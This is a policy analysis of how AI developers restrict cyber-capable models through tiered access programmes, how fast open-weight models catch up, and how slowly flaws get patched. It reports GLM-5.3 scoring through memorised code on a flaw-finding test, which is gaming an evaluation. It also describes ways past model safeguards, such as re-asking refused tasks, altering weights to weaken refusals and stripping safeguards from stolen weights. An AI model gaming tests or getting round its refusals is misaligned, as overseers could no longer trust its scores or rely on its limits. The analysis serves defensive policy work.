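In May 2025, almost a year before Mythos Preview, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, proposed a method for making this choice. It coined the term "differential access" for shaping who gets AI cyber capabilities, and when, so that defenders gain more than attackers. Ee and Kraprayoon, who helped write the proposal, stress in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) that differential access requires getting a capability to defenders and helping them use it, as well as keeping it from attackers.

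Under the scheme, a developer chooses to promote access, manage it or deny it by default. Promoting access means spreading the tool as widely as possible, perhaps by publishing it or paying people to adopt it. Managing access means vetting users, giving some more access than others and monitoring what they do. Denying access by default means turning away everyone except a few defenders, and in the strictest version only the developer and governments can use the tool.

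The choice depends mainly on how capable the model is. IAPS uses a scale from AISI that runs from 0, for no hacking skill, through apprentice and expert levels to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. The developer rates the model on each kind of task and goes by the highest rating, so a model that is mediocre at most tasks but excellent at writing exploits counts as dangerous. The developer also considers how much others depend on each possible user, and whether that user could run the model safely and keep it from being stolen. Restricting the model achieves little if attackers can already download an equivalent.

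A hospital's monitoring software may raise thousands of security alerts a day, most of them false. A tool that sorts these alerts and puts the likely break-ins at the top would give an attacker little beyond a better idea of what gets noticed. The hospitals that need it most have few security staff and might never apply to a restricted programme, so the developer should promote the tool, ideally by getting it into products that hospitals already own.

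A tool that reads source code and reports exploitable flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders, so its developer should manage access to it. The developer could start with the makers of operating systems and the maintainers of common open-source libraries, and check that they scan only code they own or have permission to test. More users could join as patches reach customers. A water utility can wait longer than the company that makes its controllers, because the utility can't change the controllers' code.

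If the tool is an agent that can break into well-defended networks on its own, as skilfully as a state's hackers, the developer should deny access by default. A hospital would still benefit from knowing how such an agent would get in, so IAPS suggests offering attacks as a service. The developer or a government agency keeps the agent, uses it to attack the hospital's network with permission, and gives the hospital a report. But a few testers can examine only a few networks, so if a rival state then builds or steals a similar agent, most defenders will have had no practice against one.

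These examples assume three separate tools, but a frontier model can do all three jobs. If its highest rating decided who got access, the developer would have to restrict the whole model, and the hospital would lose its alert sorter. Developers have got around this by giving different users different safeguards. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates the method on a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write a working exploit and offers defensive help instead. For a vetted user, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but won't run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for the most trusted users, will do that too. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than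 GPT-5.5, so the method works only if users can't get around the refusals.

### Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber

Anthropic began close to the "deny" end of the scheme and OpenAI in the middle. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing itself. They included big technology companies, the bank JPMorganChase, and two large security vendors, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Spread over roughly 50 organisations, the credits come to about $2 million each. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $20,000, so each organisation's share would pay for about a hundred like it.

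On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access to the model.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February, with $10 million in grants for using its models, according to The Machine Herald's *OpenAI Introduces Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), an article written by an AI model. OpenAI checks the identity of the individuals and organisations that apply. By May the programme had three levels of access: GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards, GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals for vetted defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for a small preview group responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI still blocks vetted defenders from using its models to steal passwords, hide inside a network or attack other people's systems. From 1 June, individuals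 using its most permissive models had to protect their accounts with a phishing-resistant login method.

OpenAI now presents much of this work under the name Daybreak. The two programmes seem to overlap, since on OpenAI's website the internet company Akamai, a Daybreak partner, calls the early abilities of GPT-5.5 "with trusted access" encouraging. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the mainline models for common work, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised ones. In August, CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reported partnerships with 16 large security vendors. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak by 3 September. OpenAI also committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it wants defenders to use within six months.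 Water and electricity suppliers, local governments and community banks are among those given priority. Much of the sum is access to OpenAI's own products, so it may cost the company less than $1 billion.

Over the same months, Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's wider approach to access. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code. They get a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they can't give the model their own instructions. Anthropic reasons that the worst misuse happens when someone can steer a model directly.

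On 6 October Anthropic opened three tiers of access to its newest models, including Mythos 5.1, and moved Glasswing's members into the top tier. The table is based on its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
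| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and flight systems | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations applying for the upper tiers must also confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their testers use. By default, Anthropic keeps records of all participants' activity to look for misuse. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify for the top tier, because Anthropic expects Defense Access to meet most operators' needs. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new application for the top tier.

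In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt criticised both companies' earlier programmes because a login does not secure anything by itself, and both companies still face that criticism. A hospital also needs staff who can connect the model to its systems and judge the results, and enough money, since Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt also thought federal agencies and infrastructure operators should have been more involved. The companies have since admitted more operators, and OpenAI is paying for training as well as access. One of its pilots trains public-sector and water-system defenders through MS-ISAC, which state and local bodies use to share information about threats.

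### Reach or consequence

Even a large programme has to admit some people before others. Ee and Kraprayoon describe two ways to rank them. A developer can rank by reach, starting with suppliers whose work protects many others, such as cloud companies, security vendors and open-source maintainers. Or it can rank by consequence, starting where a successful attack would do the most harm.

Organisations share much of their software, which is a reason to give access to suppliers whose products are widely used. Attackers recently put malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source package that many AI tools depend on, and the code stole credentials from anyone who installed the package. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, got into American critical networks through flaws in equipment from Cisco, Fortinet and Ivanti. Helping one such supplier helps thousands of customers, most of whom will never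 need to use the model themselves.

The official category of critical infrastructure is too broad to be much use for ranking systems by consequence, since in the United States it includes shopping malls. Ee and Kraprayoon would put energy, water, transport and communications first on the civilian side, and the systems that control nuclear weapons first on the military side. They would also consider how long repairs take. A power grid with good fail-safes may be back within hours, while a damaged water plant could be out for days.

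Suppose a developer can admit only one more organisation this month, and the candidates are a security company with 20,000 customers, a water utility that supplies two million people, and a military office that maintains the software for nuclear command. The security company has the widest reach, since the other two protect only their own systems. But if the developer ranks them by the consequences of an attack, the military office comes first, and the security company probably comes last if an attack on it would mostly expose business data. Helping the security company might not help the others at all. Its products may protect the utility's office computers but not its pumps, and the nuclear software is custom-built. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that only the federal government is in a position to secure code that it owns and maintains itself.

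Anthropic's selection in June mixed the two rankings. The company estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. That is a measure of harm, but a rule like this will usually favour suppliers. A company that makes software for utilities around the world might pass, while a utility serving a city of two million would fall far short.

A better way to combine them is to choose which systems to protect by consequence and who gets the model by reach. If water comes first, the model should go to the companies that make pump controllers and to the security vendors that utilities already use, and the utilities should get patches and visiting engineers. This also suits their abilities, since a controller maker has programmers, while a small utility may have one person looking after all its computers. This approach doesn't work for nuclear command,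 where the government has to use the model itself.

### The case for releasing a model to everyone

Any ranking leaves people out. Glasswing had about 200 members after the June expansion, but Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The programme had therefore reached at most about one in a thousand of them. Many of the rest own software that no partner has reason to read, such as a hospital's own booking system. If the model were on general sale, they could search their own code. Ferren, the former Pentagon strategist, thinks wide access is worth the risk from attackers.

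Wide release would also let outsiders check developers' claims. Ee and Kraprayoon support managed access but concede that it makes it hard to know whether Mythos was as big an advance as Anthropic said. Such doubts go back at least to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages because it feared that people would use later versions for disinformation. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recalls that episode and notes that some people saw the restrictions on Mythos as a publicity stunt.

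A frontier model can do much more than find security holes. Ee and Kraprayoon accept that holding it back also delays its other benefits, some of which could save lives.

The usual reply to the first argument is that there are already plenty of reports of flaws and too few people to fix them. In June, Anthropic described verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck. If the maintainers of a shared library have more reports than they can read, another thousand people searching it will mostly make the queue longer, while an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. This reply is convincing for shared software but much less so for the hospital's booking system, where the people who find flaws can also fix them and nobody else is looking for them.

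A few independent testers can check a developer's claims without a general release, as AISI and Irregular have done. But such testers depend on the developer for access, and RUSI reports that there is no agreement on how much they need. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it.

Anthropic released Fable 5, with the dangerous cyber functions blocked, about two months after it announced Mythos Preview. Most people who wanted help with chemistry or accounts therefore waited about two months. Security teams waited longer, because the blocks also interfered with their work. In August, many defenders still faced high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

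Neither company argues for permanent restriction, and Anthropic is working towards general access to Mythos-level abilities. The disagreement is mostly about how good the safeguards must be before access widens. For a model that finds flaws in software everyone shares, the benefits of a short restricted period seem to outweigh the drawbacks, provided that the people who maintain that software have access.

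### Does restricted access favour large firms?

A restricted programme also affects competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now compete on access to models as well. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from the start. A smaller rival had to use a weaker model, and its customers could see which firms were on Anthropic's list.

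Admission rules can unintentionally have the same effect. To get Red Team Access, a testing firm can point to an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and provide a redacted report or a client reference. Each rule has a sensible purpose, but together they are easier for an established company to meet. Anthropic also doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves, so a start-up with such a product has to wait.

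The developers can answer that large suppliers come first because they protect the most people, including small firms. They have also spent money on those they left out. In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, and an independent researcher with a paid account can now apply for Defense Access. But the credits came four months after the first partners got the model and the wider tiers six months after, which are long delays when models improve this quickly.

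RUSI asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what people can do if they are refused. Anthropic's published rules are now fairly detailed, and a rejected applicant can try again after seven days. But Anthropic judges both applications itself, and it can withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. That may be reasonable for an ordinary product, but it is harder to justify when access determines which water companies can test their defences. An outside body that could review refusals would help.

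### Allies

A hospital in Lyon and a hospital in Ohio may run the same operating system. When its American maker fixes a flaw, the patch protects both, so allied countries have gained from Glasswing without belonging to it. American systems also depend on foreign suppliers. If a German company makes the controllers in an American water plant, the plant's safety depends on whether that company can find flaws in them in time. Ee and Kraprayoon note that large US firms dominated the first Glasswing group, although many important suppliers are elsewhere.

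American policy has not followed this logic consistently. On 2 June, the day Anthropic extended Glasswing to more than 15 countries, Trump signed the order that puts the US government ahead of every other partner. The Commerce Department's directive ten days later made no exception for allies. RUSI concluded that allied users can lose a frontier model overnight if Washington wants them to. European leaders met Trump and AI executives at the G7 summit in France that month, but according to RUSI they did not discuss the directive.

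Washington has reason to be careful, because someone could steal access from any new recipient, and American officials can't easily check a foreign company's staff. But nationality is a poor test of that risk. The June directive shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the company had already vetted, while an American firm with careless security would have passed. Another version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists more relevant criteria: whether someone might divert the capability, whether local law could force a user to hand over access, and whether the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. The last criterion could still exclude a contractor that protects an allied army's networks.

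Allied governments have obtained uneven access so far. Britain has done best at testing. AISI examined GPT-6.2 Astra in November, shortly before the model's release, so Britain's early access survived the summer's disputes. The European Union instead has legal powers under its AI Act, which lets the EU's AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. The rules for doing so are public, unlike the classified American threshold. RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is also their regulator.

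SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos Preview in June for defensive use. Neither runs a national power grid or health service, so the benefit to those systems depends on what the two bodies examine and pass on. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that a small number of Indian organisations also got access. The organisations are unnamed, so it isn't clear whether any of them belong to the government.

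OpenAI said in September that it intended to extend its subsidised programme to partner countries within weeks, and Anthropic is working with the US government to make more foreign organisations eligible for its top tier. But US officials take part in each review for that tier, so the US government has a say in whether a French grid operator can test its own network with that level of access.

Some countries would rather not depend on that. A group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans to design what it calls Britain's first fully sovereign frontier model, and the European Commission has proposed a package to build up Europe's own AI industry. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. RUSI expects restrictions like those of June to encourage more such choices. These choices would give allies more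 independence, but a national model well behind the frontier would miss flaws that an attacker with a better model could find.

Products that deliver only patches and alerts could reach allies with less risk, because a foreign user would never control the model behind them. A Norwegian utility could get the same list of flaws as an American one without anyone in Norway being able to ask the model for an exploit. The utility would still need somebody to make the repairs, and it would lose the service if the US government cut off foreign users again.

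## How long does a head start last?

The best open-weight models of 2026 were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. That gap is the most useful public measure of how long defenders have before many attackers can use an equivalent model. For a single known flaw, that time can be a few hours, because a good model can turn a published patch into an attack.

### Routes to an attacker

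A rival can build an equivalent model without waiting for anyone's release, and it may already be training something similar when the leader announces a result. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI counts both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. A shortage of computing power slows rivals down. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) puts the US share of the world's high-end AI computing at about three-quarters and China's at 15%. US export controls on chips are meant to preserve that gap, but Chinese companies can rent computers abroad.

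A rival can start distillation, or training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, once it can query the stronger model, which is usually the day that model goes on sale. Developers can slow this by closing suspicious accounts or by giving suspected copiers worse answers. According to Ferren, Anthropic did the latter secretly with Fable 5 and apologised on 11 June after it came out. Honest customers wrongly suspected of copying would have got worse answers without knowing why.

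Anyone who steals a model's weights (its trained parameters) gets the whole model and can strip out its safeguards. The theft can happen as soon as the weights exist, perhaps months before release. Better security is the main defence, but OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly could not yet withstand sophisticated state espionage. A stolen login does less damage because the developer can close the account, whereas it has no way to recall copied weights.

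Once a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone has the capability on the same day and the developer can't withdraw it. The developer can, however, delay publication. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, held back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Training a model to refuse harmful requests achieves much less than delaying publication. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers just asked again. Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by altering its weights, and the model could still do most of its normal work, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026).

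Attackers who read patches learn about one flaw at a time, but quickly. Working backwards from a patch used to take scarce specialists a long time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches and 21 for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, whose source code isn't public. The model built eight working exploits from each set. Its first demonstration attack on Windows took 31 minutes and its slowest exploit took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Real attackers used a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in a program called Marimo after less than ten hours, Digital Today reports, though it does not say whether they had help from AI.

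Attackers can start working on an exploit before any user receives the patch. Firefox's source code is public, so a fix can appear there before the update that contains it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A software maker could slow attackers down by publishing the fix and the update together, but it can do less about users who install updates late.

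### The adaptation buffer

An adaptation buffer is the period between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability, when society can prepare. Ee and Kraprayoon credit the idea to "some researchers" and apply it to cyber defence, comparing restrictions on AI access to a Covid lockdown. A lockdown is worthwhile only if people use the time to make and distribute vaccines. China kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were less effective than the Western mRNA vaccines, and many vulnerable old people did not take them. A wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended.

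Defenders' head start can last longer against some attackers than others. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights a month after defenders begin using it, the defenders lose their head start against that service, but criminals may still be months away from having a similar model. A water company worried about ransomware can therefore have much more time than an agency worried about a hostile state.

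Researchers can't directly observe when a capability becomes widely available to attackers, so they usually measure how long open-weight models take to match the scores of earlier closed models. This lag differs by capability. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about 7 months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, compared with only 4 months on its general index in the spring. The lag varies partly because developers choose which capabilities to work on. Chinese companies have been tuning their open-weight models specifically for cyber tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The length of a head start also depends on what an attacker needs besides the model. A secret weakness in a cryptographic method could spread through a single leaked document, without any model.

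### What the estimates measure

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. This used a generous test, in which Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the leading model's, the lag grew to six months.

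The blogger yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a simpler rule on a different index. If an open-weight model comes out on date D, and T is the earliest date on which a closed model had an equal or higher score, the lag is

D − T.

GLM-5.2, released in June, matched GPT-5.4 with a lag of 3.4 months. This release-day figure slightly understates how far behind open-weight models are, because the lag grows until a better open-weight model appears. Without one, a 3.4-month lag becomes 4.4 months a month later. Epoch's daily average includes this growth.

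In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the hacking ability of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of older closed models. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released 4 months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released 5 months earlier. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly 7 months older. V4-Pro did worse than a model 7 months older that was not a leader even at that time. AISI treats the results from its simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

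| Source | Published | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 on release | 3.4 months |
| Ferren | June 2026 | Range of estimates for China's leading models | 3 to 8 months |
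| Ee and Kraprayoon | June 2026 | Past trend for open-weight models | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of the gap vary partly because they compare different models and skills. Some of China's leading models don't have publicly available weights, and a model can be close to the frontier in mathematics but well behind it in long cyberattacks. The rule used to measure the gap matters about as much, since Epoch's two tests give results two months apart on the same data.

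It is also unclear whether the lag is growing. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so its July figure suggests that these models were catching up. Epoch's October figure of 6 to 7 months is near the top of AISI's July range, but Epoch used different tests, about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well a model builds exploits.

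Averages are a poor guide to how long a lead will last when the leader makes a sudden jump. On Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend. AISI warned in July that its figures couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, partly did. On a test of attacks on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari. But Epoch's estimate suggests a lag of 6 or 7 months, which would put GLM-5.3 level with leading models from before the Mythos Preview announcement. GLM-5.3 had therefore nearly caught Mythos Preview on one kind of task, but not at hacking in general.

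If the lag of 6 to 7 months also holds for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, an open-weight equivalent would arrive in March or April 2027. Haigh, the British official who expects one during 2027, may be using similar reasoning.

### From test scores to real attacks

Defenders probably have longer than benchmark scores suggest before open-weight models match closed ones. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. Memorisation may also raise scores. The testing company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers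 the original program can spot what was changed, but that wouldn't help it find an unknown flaw in a program it has never seen. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it isn't certain that memorisation makes the gap between open-weight and closed models look smaller than it is.

Irregular also ran GLM-5.3 through 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. Irregular had first seen a similar progression in closed models with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The US testing centre CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

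But many attackers don't need the strongest model. Axios reports that open-source AI agents took part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government in 2026. Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker on a fixed budget can therefore make many more attempts with a cheap, weaker model. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, but a determined attacker would.

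Skilled people can also get more out of a model. Kumari reports that researchers working with GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a visitor's computer. In another trial, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into an exploit. That took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, and cost $20.40.

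All these estimates measure the time between one model's release and another's. Criminals need time to build tools around a new model and choose targets, so their first serious attack may come weeks or months after its release. But a defender can't rely on that extra time, especially against a state that has its tools ready.

### How much does distillation explain?

To distil a model, a company sends it a large number of prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The company doesn't need the stronger model's weights, and it can skip much of the expensive trial and error that produced them. Export controls on chips don't stop this because the answers travel over the internet.

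Elbaum reports that Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of sending its Claude models millions of queries through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, warned in a memo that the interfaces through which customers use American models were an "unprotected pipeline" to adversaries. Anthropic is well placed to spot such a campaign because it can see its own account records, but it competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check those records. Even complete records of the queries wouldn't show how much they improved the laboratories' models.

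A more specific claim about GLM-5.2 has less evidence behind it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, who had tested the model on cybersecurity investigations, suggested it might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. GPT-5.5 went on sale less than eight weeks before GLM-5.2 became available, so Z.ai would have had to distill it quickly.

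To say what share of the catching up distillation explains, one would need to know how far behind the Chinese models would be without it. Call that lag N, and call the observed lag L. Distillation has then removed a fraction

(N − L) / N

of the lag. If L is 4 months and N would have been 5, the fraction is a fifth. If N would have been 12, it is two-thirds. Researchers can estimate L, but finding N would mean training the same model again without the copied answers, and only the accused companies could do that.

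Elbaum accepts that distillation's share is hard to quantify but thinks it is "highly likely" to be significant. He argues that Chinese companies have too little computing power to discover frontier capabilities by brute force, and that talent, better methods and rented computers can't make up for this. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on his judgement about those other advantages.

GLM-5.3's result on the V8 test suggests that distillation can't be the whole explanation. Mythos Preview was never on general sale, so Z.ai could not have copied it in the ordinary way. Z.ai might have got unauthorised access, or learned general coding and reasoning skills from other American models that were on sale. It might also have done the cyber training itself. The company says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, some in the Linux kernel, and a search on that scale would give it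 plenty of material to train on.

### Which lag early access lengthens

Nearly all published estimates measure the lag behind models that developers have released or at least announced. The lag behind models still held inside a company is longer. The Interconnects newsletter article *GLM-5.3* says the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are almost certainly much stronger than anything Z.ai or Moonshot AI has. American companies take months to release a model, and Chinese ones keep improving theirs in the meantime, so part of the apparent closeness comes from American caution. Nobody outside the companies can measure the longer lag properly, because the companies don't publish when a model first reached a given ability.

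Giving defenders early access to a model can lengthen the time rivals take to match it, measured from when the model is finished. It never lengthens that time measured from public release, and may shorten it. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 January, gives it to defenders that day, and can release it publicly on either 1 March or 1 May. One rival, working independently, will have an equivalent model on 1 September whichever date the developer chooses. Another relies on distillation and will need six months after the public release to produce an equivalent.

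| Public release | Rival | Rival's equivalent | Lag behind public release | Lag behind held model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Either | 1 September | 6 months | 8 months |
| 1 May | Working independently | 1 September | 4 months | 8 months |
| 1 May | Relying on distillation | 1 November | 6 months | 10 months |

Waiting until May to release the model does not slow the independent rival, but defenders who get it in January can still use all eight months instead of starting on release day. The wait delays the copying rival by two months, which gives defenders that extra time.

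The table assumes that the public version blocks the dangerous functions. If it doesn't, or if attackers quickly get around the block, they can use the developer's own model from the day of release. The defenders' head start is then two months with the March release and four with the May one, however far behind the rivals are. A hold lengthens the head start most reliably in this case, but it also makes everyone else wait longer for the model.

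Elbaum wants the Pentagon to negotiate exclusive use of important new models before the public gets them, and to pay the developers for lost sales. He concedes that a rival could send hundreds of thousands of queries within days of release to copy a model. But he argues that American companies bring out new models every four to six months, so the next one would be ready by the time the rival had copied the last. This plan works only while the releases keep coming. OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back in autumn 2026, and a rival that builds its own models can use such a pause to catch up.

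## Can critical systems be repaired in the time gained?

Defenders have roughly six or seven months before anyone can download a model that hacks as well as the best closed one. Whether that is enough time to repair critical systems depends on the work done after a model reports a flaw, and people who have never used the model do most of that work.

### One flaw, from the model to the pump

Anthropic's models found a flaw in open62541, a free software library that lets industrial machines exchange readings and commands. The public disclosure dashboard of Anthropic (2026) lists the flaw's severity as "high". The library checks the size of an incoming data table by multiplying its dimensions. An attacker can choose dimensions so large that the product wraps around to a harmless-looking number, and then make the program write to memory it should never touch.

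Suppose that a water utility's pump controllers contain this library. The utility is imaginary, and the table marks the delays that are assumptions.

| Step | Who does it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | The AI developer | Hours or days |
| Confirm that it is real | A security firm that the developer pays | 30 days, mostly queueing (assumed) |
| Fix the library | Its maintainers | 14 days, an average for serious flaws |
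| Put the fix into the controller's software and test it | The controller's maker | 90 days (assumed) |
| Tell the utility | The maker, and perhaps CISA | Days, or never |
| Install the new software | The utility | Until the next yearly shutdown (assumed) |

Anthropic uses six outside firms to confirm findings and says this human review is the step that limits its pace. By 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 findings. Even if they did all of those reviews after April, the rest would take almost three more years at the same pace. Serious flaws are reviewed first, so 30 days is plausible for this one, but many lesser findings may wait far longer.

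The two-week figure for writing a fix comes from Anthropic's May update and can only describe flaws that someone fixed. There may be a further delay before the fix reaches users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) describes fixes that exist in a project's main code but are missing from the released version that people install.

The controller's maker then has to notice that the library's fix affects its product. Some makers may take more than 90 days. *Launched*, by Dragos, which sells industrial security, describes several cases in which makers took longer than that to disclose flaws that attackers were already using. The utility may also miss the maker's announcement. Forescout, another security company, counted 134 makers that had published flaws in industrial products without a matching CISA advisory.

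With these delays, the patch is ready on about day 134. If shutdowns come once a year, the average wait is another six months, so the typical utility installs the patch around day 316. Attackers who get an equivalent model on day 200 would have almost four months to use the flaw. Installation is the slowest step here, and the AI developer has no influence over it. The utility could isolate its controllers much earlier, but only if somebody tells it to.

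### What Glasswing and similar programmes have fixed

Project Glasswing's partners repair their own products privately, and nobody has published how many of the 10,000 or more serious flaws they had found by early June are now fixed. *Glasswing* (KIberblick, 2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part. There, Anthropic scans free software and reports the flaws to its maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded both the reporting and patching figures for May.

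| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled in five months, but the number without one tripled. In May, Anthropic attributed the low share partly to timing, since most maintainers were still within the 90 days that its policy allows. By November, every flaw reported by 22 May was past that deadline, so timing no longer explains why so many of them are unpatched. Even if all 629 patches had been for those flaws, they would cover only 39% of them. Anthropic may be missing some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. However, it counts a flaw as patched once a fix is available,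 even if no one has installed it.

Confirmation rates look much better, with the outside firms judging 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed (94.2%) to be real. But that total includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't think are worth fixing. The firms have also reviewed only a sixth of the findings. The models overrate severity too. Of 1,752 findings that they had rated high or critical by May, reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical.

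VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher account, counting only 217 fixes, 15 of them new since September. VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while Anthropic's total of 629 also includes fixes whose entries don't have that status. The larger figure seems the better measure of repair. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, as Anthropic does.

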